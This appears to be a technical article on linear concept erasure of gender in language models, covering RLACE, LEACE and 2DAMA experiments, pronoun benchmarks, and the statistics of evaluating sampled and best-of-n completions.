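Roger first got his explanation backwards because he had swapped the titles of two plots. He believed that the classifier had found the direction along which men and women differ most and that RLACE had found one with a cleaner separation. This was puzzling because the model seemed to ignore its largest differences. After fixing the mistake, he reported that the classifier finds a clean but small separation and RLACE a large difference. This resolved the puzzle, but a classifier was still a poor way to find the directions that matter most.

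For example, suppose gender appears in two coordinates that are independent and normally distributed within each gender. The first averages 1 for women and −1 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 10 for women and −10 for men, with a standard deviation of 10. The best linear classifier is right about 99% of the time and depends almost entirely on the first coordinate, where the groups barely overlap. Removing the classifier's direction leaves the second coordinate nearly intact, and a new classifier can use that coordinate to reach 84% accuracy.

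If the later layers choose the pronoun by adding the two coordinates, the average difference between women and men falls only from 22 to about 20, so the text hardly changes. Removing the mean projection direction instead reduces both the difference and the new classifier's advantage to zero. Roger's two directions were closer together than the ones in this example, with a cosine of 0.6 compared with about 0.12 here.

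Roger later accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation that a classifier's direction depends largely on the points near the border between the groups. They illustrate this with two datasets whose groups have the same outlines but different distributions of points inside. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, gives the same direction for both datasets. Removing that direction by projection mixes the groups thoroughly in one dataset but leaves them mostly separable in the other. Roger's classifier wasn't a support vector machine, but he expected one to give similar results, and the original INLP experiments had used one.

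Ravfogel wrote that the finding had surprised his group too. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Removing the direction that shows a concept most clearly still leaves some of the concept in the other directions. He added that INLP has to remove many directions even on the data used to fit it, so the problem isn't poor generalization to new data.

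The mathematics is simplest for linear regression. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row, centered so that every column averages zero, and let y list the labels, 1 for women and −1 for men. The least-squares predictor has the weights

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

However, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that Xᵀy is the direction to remove to prevent any linear regression from predicting the label. With equal numbers of women and men, Xᵀy points from the men's average to the women's average, the direction that mean projection removes. The extra factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ in w gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely. This helps prediction because those directions are noisy, but it turns w away from large differences that a later layer may depend on.

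### Transplanting gender in GPT-J

In a follow-up study, Fabien Roger looked for directions that affect what a model writes, mainly in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. He tested each direction by transplanting it. He ran the model on "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", took the coordinate along d from the first sentence and everything at right angles to d from the second, and let the later layers continue from the mixture. If d carries all the gender information that the model uses, the prediction should match that of the "her" sentence. For a token such as "pink", with L for its log probability, he defined

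success = (L(mixture) − L(his)) / (L(her) − L(his))

For instance, if "pink" has a probability of 1 in 100 after the "her" sentence and 1 in 10,000 after the "his" sentence, a probability of 1 in 1,000 for the mixture counts as 50% success.

Roger found the directions using simple patterns such as "She took", which the model should continue with "her". Directions from plain classifiers did almost as badly as the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" in the model's last step. RLACE worked fairly well, and it was the only existing method he tried whose direction also worked on harder prompts, like the ones about colors, and to some extent in French. He then introduced causal direction extraction (CDE), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that does best on the transplant test. CDE did slightly better than RLACE, but he later played down the comparison because RLACE's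 results varied from run to run.

GPT-2 showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Plain classifiers worked better there than in GPT-J, and so did a method Nanda had suggested in the earlier discussion, which was to use the direction in which a small change most increases "she" relative to "he". On GPT-2 this method was almost as good as RLACE, although it generalized less well. Roger also reported that the difference between the class averages is close to RLACE's direction and takes very little compute.

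One weakness of the transplant test is that a direction carrying everything in the activation, not only gender, would score 100%. Roger therefore also tried the gender directions on prompts about American politics and about true and false statements, where they should have no effect. At layer 7, removing RLACE's direction had a slightly larger effect on these prompts than removing CDE's did.

He also tried to find a direction by making GPT-2 as bad as possible at choosing gendered words while leaving unrelated text unchanged, but the result never matched CDE's. One reason he gave was that this objective rewards making some correct words extremely improbable, which is close to the damage Nanda had warned about.

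Roger later added a note saying he was less excited about CDE. It worked much less well on ordinary web text in which he had swapped names and pronouns, whereas removing the difference between the averages still worked reasonably well. A more serious problem for erasure was that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce measured bias on gender-bias benchmarks. A direction can control the pronoun after a few sentence patterns without controlling every association a benchmark measures. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similarly partial effect in a model that answers questions about images. After the removal of one gender direction at one layer, the model still described the nurse as female in 30% of its answers.

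### Newer evidence on classifier directions

Studies from 2026 support Roger's observation that a good classifier direction can have little effect on behavior, but they also show that the model may still use the concept. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. On this task and a similar one, removing a classifier's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, but the models could still have been using the information, since a new classifier recovered its full accuracy after the edit. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as INLP does, nine of ten combinations of model and task lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. When the same number of random directions were removed, the loss was at most 3.9%.

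Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same label twice, as (y, y). Removing the first copy makes the model fail if later layers use that copy and has no effect if they use the second, but y is still in the activation either way. Roger's drop from 95% to 90% also implies that the edit didn't erase gender. Most of the gender information was still in place, so the nearly unchanged text couldn't show whether GPT-2 needed it.

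Sadeghi and Becker computed a series of directions running from one suited to classification to the difference between class averages. They looked for where in the series directions stop being best for classification and become best for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in all six combinations the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best classifying direction was. For truthfulness, the best classifying direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages, at equal disturbance to neutral text. For sentiment, it steered about as well. Sadeghi and Becker added directions instead of removing them, so their results are only indirect evidence about erasure.

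A direction can also classify examples well but change substantially when fitted on different data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions on two halves of a dataset, using two methods that separated new examples about equally well. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 when computed as differences between averages, but only 0.29 when computed with a method that adjusts for the spread of the data. The paper also removes its direction at all 80 layers of its model, because later layers can restore what an edit at one layer removes.

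A classifier-like direction can still strongly control a model's behavior. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a linear predictor of which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. They multiplied the predictor's direction by a coefficient, then added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of another. As the coefficient went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering worked best at layer 23, although the predictor generalized best at layer 32.

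Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a classifier direction for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the classifier direction and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features near the top of both changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the classifier and 1% for random features.

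Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the edited model still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time. But in one test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Counting only valid answers can't detect this shift toward "False", which is similar to the way an edited model can shift toward one pronoun.

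## Choosing prompts and deciding which pronouns should remain

Evaluators have to decide what the erasure is for before they choose prompts, because its purpose determines which outputs count as failures. For example, "My grandmother said that he was tired" is an error if the erasure is meant to remove only stereotypes, but if the model is meant to ignore gender, the sentence is as good as the same one with "she" and should appear about as often.

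### Three aims

| Aim | After "My grandmother said that" | After "The nurse said that" | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender altogether | The same mix of pronouns as for a grandfather | That same mix | A different mix for different people |
| Drop stereotypes, keep factual gender | "she" | The same mix as for a mechanic | "he" for the grandmother, or more "she" for the nurse than for the mechanic |
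| Prefer neutral wording | "she" or "they", decided in advance | "they", or a sentence that needs no pronoun | "he" or "she" for the nurse |

A model that ignores gender will write "he" for many grandmothers. This makes it unsuitable for ordinary use, but an interpretability researcher may want such a model in order to find out what depends on gender. Fitting an eraser on sentences labeled only "woman" and "man" also pushes a model toward ignoring gender, because those labels don't separate what a text states about gender from what a reader would guess.

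If a model always writes "he", its pronouns also don't depend on the gender in the prompt. To rule this out, the target has to include a mix of pronouns as well as the absence of a gap. One option is the unedited model's overall mix across all the prompts.

Keeping factual gender requires deciding what counts as factual, which is easy for "grandmother" but harder for names. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, treat "Mary" as factually female, while acknowledging that such assumptions can be wrong. An explicit statement of someone's pronouns is clearer than a name. Each item in the MISGENDERED benchmark, which *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes, begins with such a statement. In the benchmark's original results, models used the declared pronoun about 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for gender-neutral pronouns, and 7.6% for newer pronouns such as "xe". These rates are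 low enough that when an edited model gets a declared "they" wrong, the unedited model may make the same mistake.

Neutral wording is the hardest of the three aims to measure. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) asked two models to rewrite sentences in feminine, masculine or neutral form. It compared the normal models with versions that had some neurons (single units within a layer) switched off, namely those it had linked to the other two genders. It then counted words from three lists, and the neutral list included "they", "person" and "individual". With the neutral target, the share of neutral words rose by at most 0.22 percentage points, about one extra word in 450, and in one case it fell by 0.31 points.

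Human readers noticed more than the word lists detected. Two annotators judged 200 outputs across all three targets. They found the intended gender form in 99.0% and 94.4% of outputs with the neurons off, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% of normal outputs. One annotator also thought the edited models preserved the meaning less often, in 85.9% of cases compared with 93.4%.

### A prompt set that exposes a constant pronoun

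A useful prompt set has five kinds: factual female, factual male, stereotyped, undetermined and unrelated. The table shows invented counts for 100 sampled completions per row. The sound model has dropped stereotypes and kept factual gender, and the collapsed model writes "he" for everyone. The table counts each completion once, using the first pronoun that refers to the person in the prompt. For the unrelated prompt, a pronoun for any person counts.

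| Kind of prompt | Example | Sound model: she / he / they / none | Collapsed model: she / he / they / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual female | My grandmother said that | 86 / 1 / 2 / 11 | 1 / 86 / 2 / 11 |
| Factual male | My grandfather said that | 1 / 87 / 2 / 10 | 1 / 87 / 2 / 10 |
| Stereotyped female | The nurse said that | 36 / 35 / 17 / 12 | 1 / 86 / 2 / 11 |
| Stereotyped male | The mechanic said that | 34 / 37 / 17 / 12 | 1 / 87 / 2 / 10 |
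| Undetermined | My neighbor said that | 35 / 36 / 18 / 11 | 1 / 87 / 1 / 11 |
| Unrelated | The recipe calls for | 1 / 1 / 0 / 98 | 0 / 9 / 0 / 91 |

The collapsed model contradicts the prompt only in the grandmother row. It does as well as the sound model in the grandfather row, and the gap between the nurse and mechanic prompts is close to zero for both models. A model that always wrote "she" would fail in the grandfather row instead, so the set needs both kinds of factual prompt.

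The neighbor row shows which pronouns the model writes when it has no cue. If the nurse, the mechanic and the neighbor each get "he" in 80 completions, the model favors "he" in general rather than stereotyping either job. The recipe row shows whether the edit adds pronouns to text that isn't about anyone. The other two aims call for different results on the same prompts. If the model should ignore gender, the first five rows should have roughly the same counts. If it should prefer neutral wording, the nurse, the mechanic and the neighbor should get mostly "they" or no pronoun.

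The unedited model has to answer the same prompts, because it may already favor one pronoun, and that preference could be mistaken for an effect of the eraser. Veloso and Schütze report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gives "he" an average probability of 0.55 after stereotypically male subjects, but gives "she" only 0.15 after stereotypically female ones.

"My grandmother said that he" isn't necessarily a mistake, because the grandmother may be talking about a man. For this reason, GKnow also includes 30 templates for tag questions, such as "[SUBJECT] is nice, isn't", where the next pronoun has to agree with the subject. Tag questions are better for measuring pronoun probabilities, while prompts with "said that" and "laughed because" lead to more natural completions.

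Each row should also use several templates and several people, because 100 completions of one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. The test words should be ones not used to fit the eraser. For example, Limisiewicz and colleagues edited their models with 219 professions and tested the models on others.

### Dropping stereotypes without losing grandmothers

Limisiewicz and colleagues developed 2DAMA to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual gender. It extends their earlier method, DAMA, and uses LEACE to find the projection. They identified the stereotype signal to remove by putting the 219 professions into 11 templates, which produced prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because". They identified the factual signal to keep from 13 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen".

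LEACE alone would remove every dimension of a layer's output that correlates with the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that this leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if the stereotype and factual gender signals are independent given the activation and correlate with it along perpendicular directions. They think the independence condition is unlikely to hold in a real model. 2DAMA therefore keeps dimensions where the stereotype's share of the covariance is below a threshold, which they set at 5%. In Llama 2 13B, this kept 12 to 22 dimensions per layer and removed 304 to 782.

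They evaluated the edited models with the regression from their earlier work. Its slopes measure how much stereotypes and factual gender affect the pronoun, and its intercept measures a general preference for "he". The last column below is the factual slope divided by the stereotype slope.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype slope | Factual slope | Intercept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 | 1.3 |
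| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 | 1.5 |

On Llama 2, 2DAMA kept 64% of the factual slope and 49% of the stereotype slope, compared with 49% and 40% without the spared dimensions. Sparing them preserved more factual gender but also more of the stereotype, which means much of the gain comes from a milder edit. On Llama 3, sparing them lowered the ratio of factual to stereotype slope.

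2DAMA handles factually female words such as "grandmother" better than plain DAMA does. For such a word with no stereotype score, plain DAMA shifted Llama 3's fitted line so that "he" became slightly more probable than "she". With 2DAMA, the line gives −0.209 + 0.051 = −0.158, so "she" is still more probable.

The Llama 2 results also show that we can learn little about the text from a measurement inside a layer. In each edited layer, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, yet half of the stereotype's effect on the pronoun remained. The edit changed only the feed-forward parts of 12 layers, so the stereotype could still reach the output through the attention parts and the other layers. In the same 12 layers, 2DAMA removed between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

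SPLICE, the method introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), seems to separate stereotypes from factual gender better. The paper compares it with LEACE and SAL on the same kind of profession data. All three projections greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes. LEACE and SAL also greatly reduced the effect of factual gender, while SPLICE preserved or increased it.

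### How entangled the two are

Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to measure how far stereotypes and factual gender depend on the same parts of a model. It has 91,490 prompts, of which their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B used 6,992. They first looked for circuits, meaning small sets of connections inside the model that reproduce at least 80% of its behavior on a task when the other connections are disabled.

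In Llama, the circuit for choosing pronouns after stereotyped subjects reproduced 87% of the model's behavior after factual nouns such as "sister", compared with 88% for the circuit found for those nouns. The circuit for factual nouns reproduced 75% of the behavior after stereotyped subjects, compared with 89% for the stereotype circuit.

Next, they picked the 50 neurons that contributed most to answers about the gender of stereotyped subjects, and set them to zero. They then compared the probabilities of the expected word, its opposite and a neutral word. For pronouns the neutral word is "they", and for questions about a person's gender it is "person". These are the results for Llama, in percent:

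| Prompts | Neurons | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Intact | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 |
| Stereotyped | 50 set to zero | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 |
| Factual | Intact | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
| Factual | 50 set to zero | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |

If a benchmark had only stereotyped prompts, the edit would look successful, because the probability of the stereotyped answer fell by about 21 points. But the probability of the correct gender on factual prompts also fell, by about 12 points. The intact model gave the right word the higher probability on every factual prompt, while the edited model favored another word on 10.4% of them. Whether the results in the first two rows are desirable depends on the aim. The probability lost by the stereotyped answer went to neutral words rather than the opposite gender, which suits someone who wants neutral wording.

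Two controls strengthen the case for entanglement. Setting 50 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing, so the damage isn't a general effect of losing neurons. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed only the neurons they had found for stereotyped prompts but not for factual ones, none of the model's preferences changed, so the neurons with a large effect on stereotypes were the ones found for both kinds of prompt.

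Setting neurons to their average instead of zero wasn't reliably safer. In Llama, it left the expected word at 88.20% on factual prompts, above the 79.86% in the table. In Olmo, it lowered the figure from 90.07% to 57.53%, whereas zeroing lowered it only to 82.80%.

The percentages in each row are shares among three words and add up to 100, so they can't show whether the model has become less likely to write any of them. The paper's other figures suggest that it has. The difference between the expected and opposite shares on factual prompts fell by a fifth, from 84.3 to 67.5 points. The paper also reports a gap between masculine and feminine words, apparently in unscaled probabilities, which fell by more than half, from 43.77 to 18.03. Both drops are possible only if the three words together lost roughly half their probability on average.

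### Reading probabilities or counting pronouns

A researcher can fill in a table like the one for the sound and collapsed models by reading the probabilities of "she", "he" and "they" at a fixed position, as Roger did for his bias scores on GPT-2, or by sampling completions and counting the pronouns in them. Reading probabilities takes little computation and has no sampling error, but it covers only one position in a sentence that the researcher wrote. Counting covers the text that a user would see, but it takes more computation and requires some difficult judgments about what to count.

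The two kinds of test can give different answers. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) adapted three datasets on misgendering (referring to people with the wrong gender) so that each item could be used in both. The tests disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those where the correct pronoun was "xe".

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a test that records only the more probable pronoun exaggerates small differences in probability, as greedy decoding does. Position also matters, because a model may give the right pronoun the highest probability in the researcher's sentence but write a completion that never includes a similar sentence, or that starts with "she" and later switches to "he".

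*Agree to Disagree?* also reports human labels for 2,400 generated texts. The labels showed that texts can misgender people in ways other than using wrong pronouns, and neither automatic test can detect these errors. For example, a completion might use "she" for a grandmother throughout but call her a proud father of three. Probabilities and sampled text can't replace each other as measurements, because the probabilities show how strong a preference is and the text shows whether it causes errors that readers would notice.

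### Errors that need no eraser

Unedited models also get pronouns wrong, especially when a passage mentions more than one person. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, using RUFF, a dataset of over 5 million short passages. In one passage, an accountant has just eaten "so her stomach was full", and then a taxpayer needs coffee because "their day had started very early". The last sentence is "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns", where only "her" is correct.

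The study tested 37 model variants with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. For most of them, it filled the blank in each passage with the matching form of "he", "she", "they" and "xe", and took the most probable version as the model's answer. Adding one sentence about a second person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people did the same task on 600 passages, and each was right 99.8% of the time.

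The errors had two main causes. A model could repeat the other person's pronoun, or it could fall back on the pronoun it produced when given only the last sentence, most often a form of "he". Gautam and colleagues set aside cases where these pronouns were the same. Of the remaining errors, 74% to 93% had one of the two causes. In models that write text from left to right, such as Llama, repetition became more common with each extra sentence about the other person, until it explained almost 85% of errors.

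RUFF scores can distinguish a model that always writes the same pronoun from one that copies the most recent pronoun. RUFF uses its four sets of pronouns equally often, so a model that always writes "he" scores 25% however many people the passage mentions. A model that copies the most recent pronoun scores 100% with one person and 0% when a second person's pronoun follows the first person's. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did well on passages about one person, but scored only 37% after five distracting sentences. However, the right pronoun is always the first one in the passage, so a model that copied the first pronoun would get everything right.

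The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and stronger ones may be harder to distract. But *GRUFF* (2026) reports a similar weakness in German, where other words in the sentence also mark gender. There too, most errors repeated the second person's pronoun.

Anyone who wants neutral wording should expect mistakes with singular "they" even before the edit. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the RUFF results as most accurate for "he", followed by "she", singular "they" and "xe". In the detailed results, however, left-to-right models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better on "xe" than on singular "they".

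It makes sense to mention only one person in each main prompt of an erasure experiment and to test passages about several people separately. If the edited model calls the accountant "they" after a sentence about the taxpayer, that is evidence against the eraser only if the unedited model does so less often.

### What to count as a pronoun

Even when the prompt mentions only one person, the model can introduce others. After "My grandmother said that", it may write "my uncle had lost his keys". A program that checks only the first pronoun will record "his" and mark a correct sentence as wrong. *Agree to Disagree?* found this problem in its own automatic count, along with cases where "them" referred to objects. Because the count scored only the first pronoun, it also missed later errors.

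"They" can be ambiguous even to a careful reader. In "The nurse said that they were out of bandages", it could mean the nurse, the ward or the hospital. Counting every "they" as neutral makes an eraser look more successful than it is, while discarding every unclear case may remove most of the evidence. It is better to count unclear cases separately and check whether the conclusion changes when all of them are treated as neutral or all as not neutral.

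Quoted speech also needs a rule. In *The nurse said that the patient had shouted "he stole my shoes"*, "he" does not refer to the nurse. A program can delete quotations before counting pronouns, but completions often reach a length limit in the middle of a quotation, and without the closing mark the program may keep words it should delete. Some completions also consist almost entirely of someone speaking as "I", which leaves no pronoun to count.

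A sentence may have no pronoun because it doesn't need one, as in "My grandmother said that dinner was ready". It can also avoid the pronoun gracefully, as in an example from GPT-4o in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), where an auditor "will provide feedback independently". But the model may have lost the ability to write pronouns where a sentence needs them. Veloso and Schütze saw signs of this in Olmo after they set five neurons to zero. Among the ten most probable next words for each stereotyped pronoun prompt, the total number of personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

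The automatic count in *Agree to Disagree?* treated a completion with no pronoun as correct. That is reasonable for misgendering, since a text that never refers to someone's gender can't get it wrong. For erasure, the same rule would give a perfect score to a model that can no longer write pronouns. Completions without a pronoun should therefore be counted separately and compared with the unedited model's count, because some models leave pronouns out anyway. According to *GIFI*, older and smaller models such as GPT-2 do this often, and larger models do it less. If GPT-2 omits the pronoun in 30 of 100 completions both before and after the edit, the eraser isn't responsible. If the number rises from 30 to 70, someone has to read those completions to find out whether the model has switched to neutral wording or stopped making sense.

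## Reading three completions, and showing the best of three

Reports on edited models often print a few completions so that readers can judge the text. A researcher who samples three completions for each prompt can print all of them, which gives a small but fair sample. Another practice, called best of three, is to print only the one that reads best. This shows what the model can write, but readers can't tell from it what the model usually writes.

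Fabien Roger printed all three completions for each prompt in his GPT-2-XL experiment, using the same seeds before and after the edit. He didn't sample any text in his follow-up study. The documented case of showing the best of three is a 2023 steering study of the same model, in which Alex Turner and four colleagues reported that they had chosen nearly all their printed examples this way. No erasure report seems to describe this practice, but the arithmetic below applies to any edited model.

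### What matched seeds do

Sampling from the original and edited models with the same seed removes most of the differences that are due to luck. Suppose that before the edit the next token is "she" with probability 0.45, "he" with probability 0.40 and something else with probability 0.15. A simple sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "she" if the number is below 0.45, "he" if it is between 0.45 and 0.85, and another word otherwise. Now suppose the edit raises "she" to 0.50 and lowers "he" to 0.35. With the same seed, both models get the same random number, so their choices differ only if that number falls between 0.45 and 0.50, which happens in 5% of runs. With different seeds, their choices would differ about 61% of the time, even though the edit did very little.

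This works only up to the first token that differs. After that, the two models continue different texts, so later differences may have little to do with the concept. In one of Roger's pairs, Brigitta calls "with her husband" before the edit and "with her child" after it. This difference could come from removing gender, or from a small change in probabilities that happened to matter for that random number.

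Using the same seeds for every prompt can produce similar completions for different prompts. Roger's third completions for Brigitta and Ezra both begin "as I was coming home from the office", after which Brigitta calls with her husband and Ezra calls with his wife. Texts this alike are hardly separate pieces of evidence about the model. It is better to use new seeds for each prompt and share them only between the edited and unedited models.

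The sampling seed doesn't control how the eraser was trained. RLACE's results vary from run to run, and Roger couldn't prevent this by setting a seed. Three completions from one trained eraser can't show how much erasers differ. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which uses LEACE to erase grammatical gender and number, deals with this by fitting three projections for each concept on different random splits of the data and running the experiment three times with each projection.

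### How little three completions settle

Here, a completion is sound if it meets the evaluator's standard, for instance by being grammatical, on topic and consistent about gender, and p is the probability that a completion is sound. Even if all three completions are sound, p could still be quite low. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is only 0.37, because at that value three sound completions in a row would occur about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

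More completions improve the bound, and also make it likelier that an occasional failure shows up at all:

| Completions, all sound | 95% lower bound on p | Chance of seeing no failures if 1 in 10 completions fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.97 | under 0.01% |

Comparing two models is even harder. With three completions per model, the most extreme result is that all three from the unedited model are sound and none from the edited model are. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the three sound completions were distributed at random among the six. Two of the 20 possible arrangements are this uneven, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10, and no result with three completions per model can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

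Fisher's test also assumes the completions are independent. If they are matched by seed, a sign test on the pairs is more appropriate. The probability that three pairs would all change in the same direction by chance is 0.25. At least six pairs would have to change, all in the same direction, for that probability to fall below 0.05. Most edits have subtler effects than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% sound to 70% with unmatched samples, an evaluator needs about 60 completions from each model.

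Small samples are just as uninformative about pronouns. A model that writes "she" and "he" equally often will use the same pronoun in all three completions a quarter of the time, so three completions that all use "he" don't establish that the model's pronoun is constant. They are some evidence for it, since a model with P(he) = 0.98 would produce them 94% of the time and a balanced model 12.5% of the time. Exactly one "she" among the three would favor the balanced model by a similar factor.

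The choice of prompt can matter more than the number of completions. In the invented counts from the previous section, the sound model wrote "he" in 36 of 100 completions about a neighbor, and the collapsed model in 87. A single "he" after the neighbor prompt is about 2.4 times as likely from the collapsed model, and three in a row are about 14 times as likely. After the grandmother prompt, the counts were 1 and 86, so a single "he" is 86 times as likely from the collapsed model. Someone who has time to read only a few completions should mostly read ones from prompts with factual gender.

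### Why researchers select

Small models often write badly even without an edit. Turner and his colleagues warned readers that GPT-2-XL's completions could be incoherent with or without steering. In one of their examples, the unedited model wrote that the Eiffel Tower is also called the Arc de Triomphe. If a researcher edits such a model and prints a single unselected completion that is nonsense, a reader can't tell whether the edit caused it.

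Bad text can also distract readers from what the experiment tests. Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, asked whether the model gives sensible reasons why one person did something to another. They developed a method to keep obscene or clumsy wording from biasing the people who rated those reasons. A researcher who picks a clean example for publication is trying to solve a similar problem, but picking the example also changes what it is evidence of.

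Turner and his colleagues said they showed the best of three completions to save space, and that this made their technique look slightly better than it was. They chose the opening example from thirty completions. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added five times the difference while the model continued "I hate you because". The steered completion is a declaration of love. They used thirty because they wanted a striking change without jarring profanity, and wrote that three would have been enough if they had allowed it.

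This is good disclosure. They stated how many completions they chose from and why the opening example was different, provided code that reproduces the full results, and printed several failures. They used unselected completions to measure how often steering worked. For instance, they sampled 100 for each of three ways of adding a "wedding" vector and counted the wedding-related words.

Every run also used a random seed of 0. Fixing the seed prevents a researcher from trying many seeds and reporting a lucky one, but it doesn't prevent picking a lucky completion from a batch generated with that seed.

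### The arithmetic of best of three

If completions are independent and the researcher always recognizes a sound one, the best of n completions is unsound only when all n are. The probability that the best one is sound is therefore

P(best of n is sound) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability that one completion is sound | Best of three | Best of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
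| 0.2 | 0.49 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Showing the best of three completions makes a model that fails half the time look reliable, and showing the best of thirty does the same for one that fails nine times in ten. But the best of three won't make a model look reliable if it almost never writes sound text.

If the report states how many completions each printed example was chosen from, and prints examples for many prompts, a reader can partly correct for the selection. Suppose each example is the best of three and nine out of ten are sound. If p is the chance that a single completion is sound, then 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.9 and p = 0.54, so the model probably writes sound text only a little more than half the time. This estimate tends to be too low if some prompts are much easier than others. If the model always succeeded on half the prompts and always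 failed on the rest, half of the printed examples would be sound and the formula would give 0.21, although the true average would be 0.50.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. If 90% of the unedited model's completions are sound and 50% of the edited model's are, the edit has lowered the rate by 40 percentage points, but selecting the best of three shrinks the difference to about 12 points. For weak models, selection instead exaggerates the difference, so the 20-point difference between 30% and 10% grows to about 39 points. Selecting from only one model is a worse error. If both models write sound text half the time and the researcher compares the edited model's best of three with a random completion from the unedited one, the edit seems to raise the share of sound completions from 50% to 88%.

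Some systems select from several completions every time they run, so users get only the selected text. The method in *ModeX* (2026) generates several answers and returns the most representative one. In the paper's news-summary examples, the rejected answers often left out important keywords, contained errors or repeated themselves. An evaluator of such a system should judge the returned answers. Showing the best of three in a report is different, because someone who runs the edited model once gets a single unselected completion.

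Built-in selection can affect pronouns too. Suppose a model writes "she" in 60% of completions, and the system draws three samples and returns one that uses the majority pronoun. The system will return "she" about 65% of the time, and more often if it draws more samples. In the limit, this resembles greedy decoding. A tally of the model's raw completions would miss this shift, so the evaluator has to count pronouns after the selection step.

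### What one good completion can prove

Picking from n completions can make an outcome at most n times as likely as it is in a single completion. This limit makes selected examples more convincing for steering than for erasure. In one of Turner and his colleagues' steered completions, people flock to the Vatican to see the Eiffel Tower. If the unedited model wrote something like that once in 10,000 completions, the best of thirty would contain it at most 0.3% of the time. Seeing it after steering is strong evidence that the edit changed what the model writes, though not that it does so reliably. In one of the two other steered completions printed with it, people go to Florence, and in the other they go to the French Quarter in New Orleans.

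One completion can't show that erasure has removed a concept. Suppose an unedited model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" in 20% of completions. A researcher who wants an example without the stereotype will find at least one among three completions 49% of the time, even without erasure. Erasure is supposed to change how often each pronoun appears, which has to be estimated from many completions.

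A coherent completion selected from a stated number of samples can still show that the edited model hasn't lost the ability to write, because a model that wrote only gibberish would have no coherent completion to select. The model could still write gibberish in most of its completions.

### How selection hides a constant pronoun

Choosing the best-written completion doesn't reveal when a model always uses the same pronoun, because each sentence reads well alone. "The mechanic said that he would call back" and "My neighbor said that he was tired" are both fine sentences. A researcher could print the most fluent completion for each of twenty such prompts, and readers would see the problem only if they noticed that "she" never appears.

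Selecting the best of several completions can hide the problem even for a prompt about a grandmother, which ought to expose it. In the invented counts for the collapsed model, only 14 of 100 grandmother completions avoid "he", most of them by using no pronoun. A researcher who rejects the rest as obviously wrong will find at least one acceptable completion 36% of the time among three samples, and 99% of the time among thirty. The researcher may think of this as discarding bad samples, but those samples are evidence of the problem.

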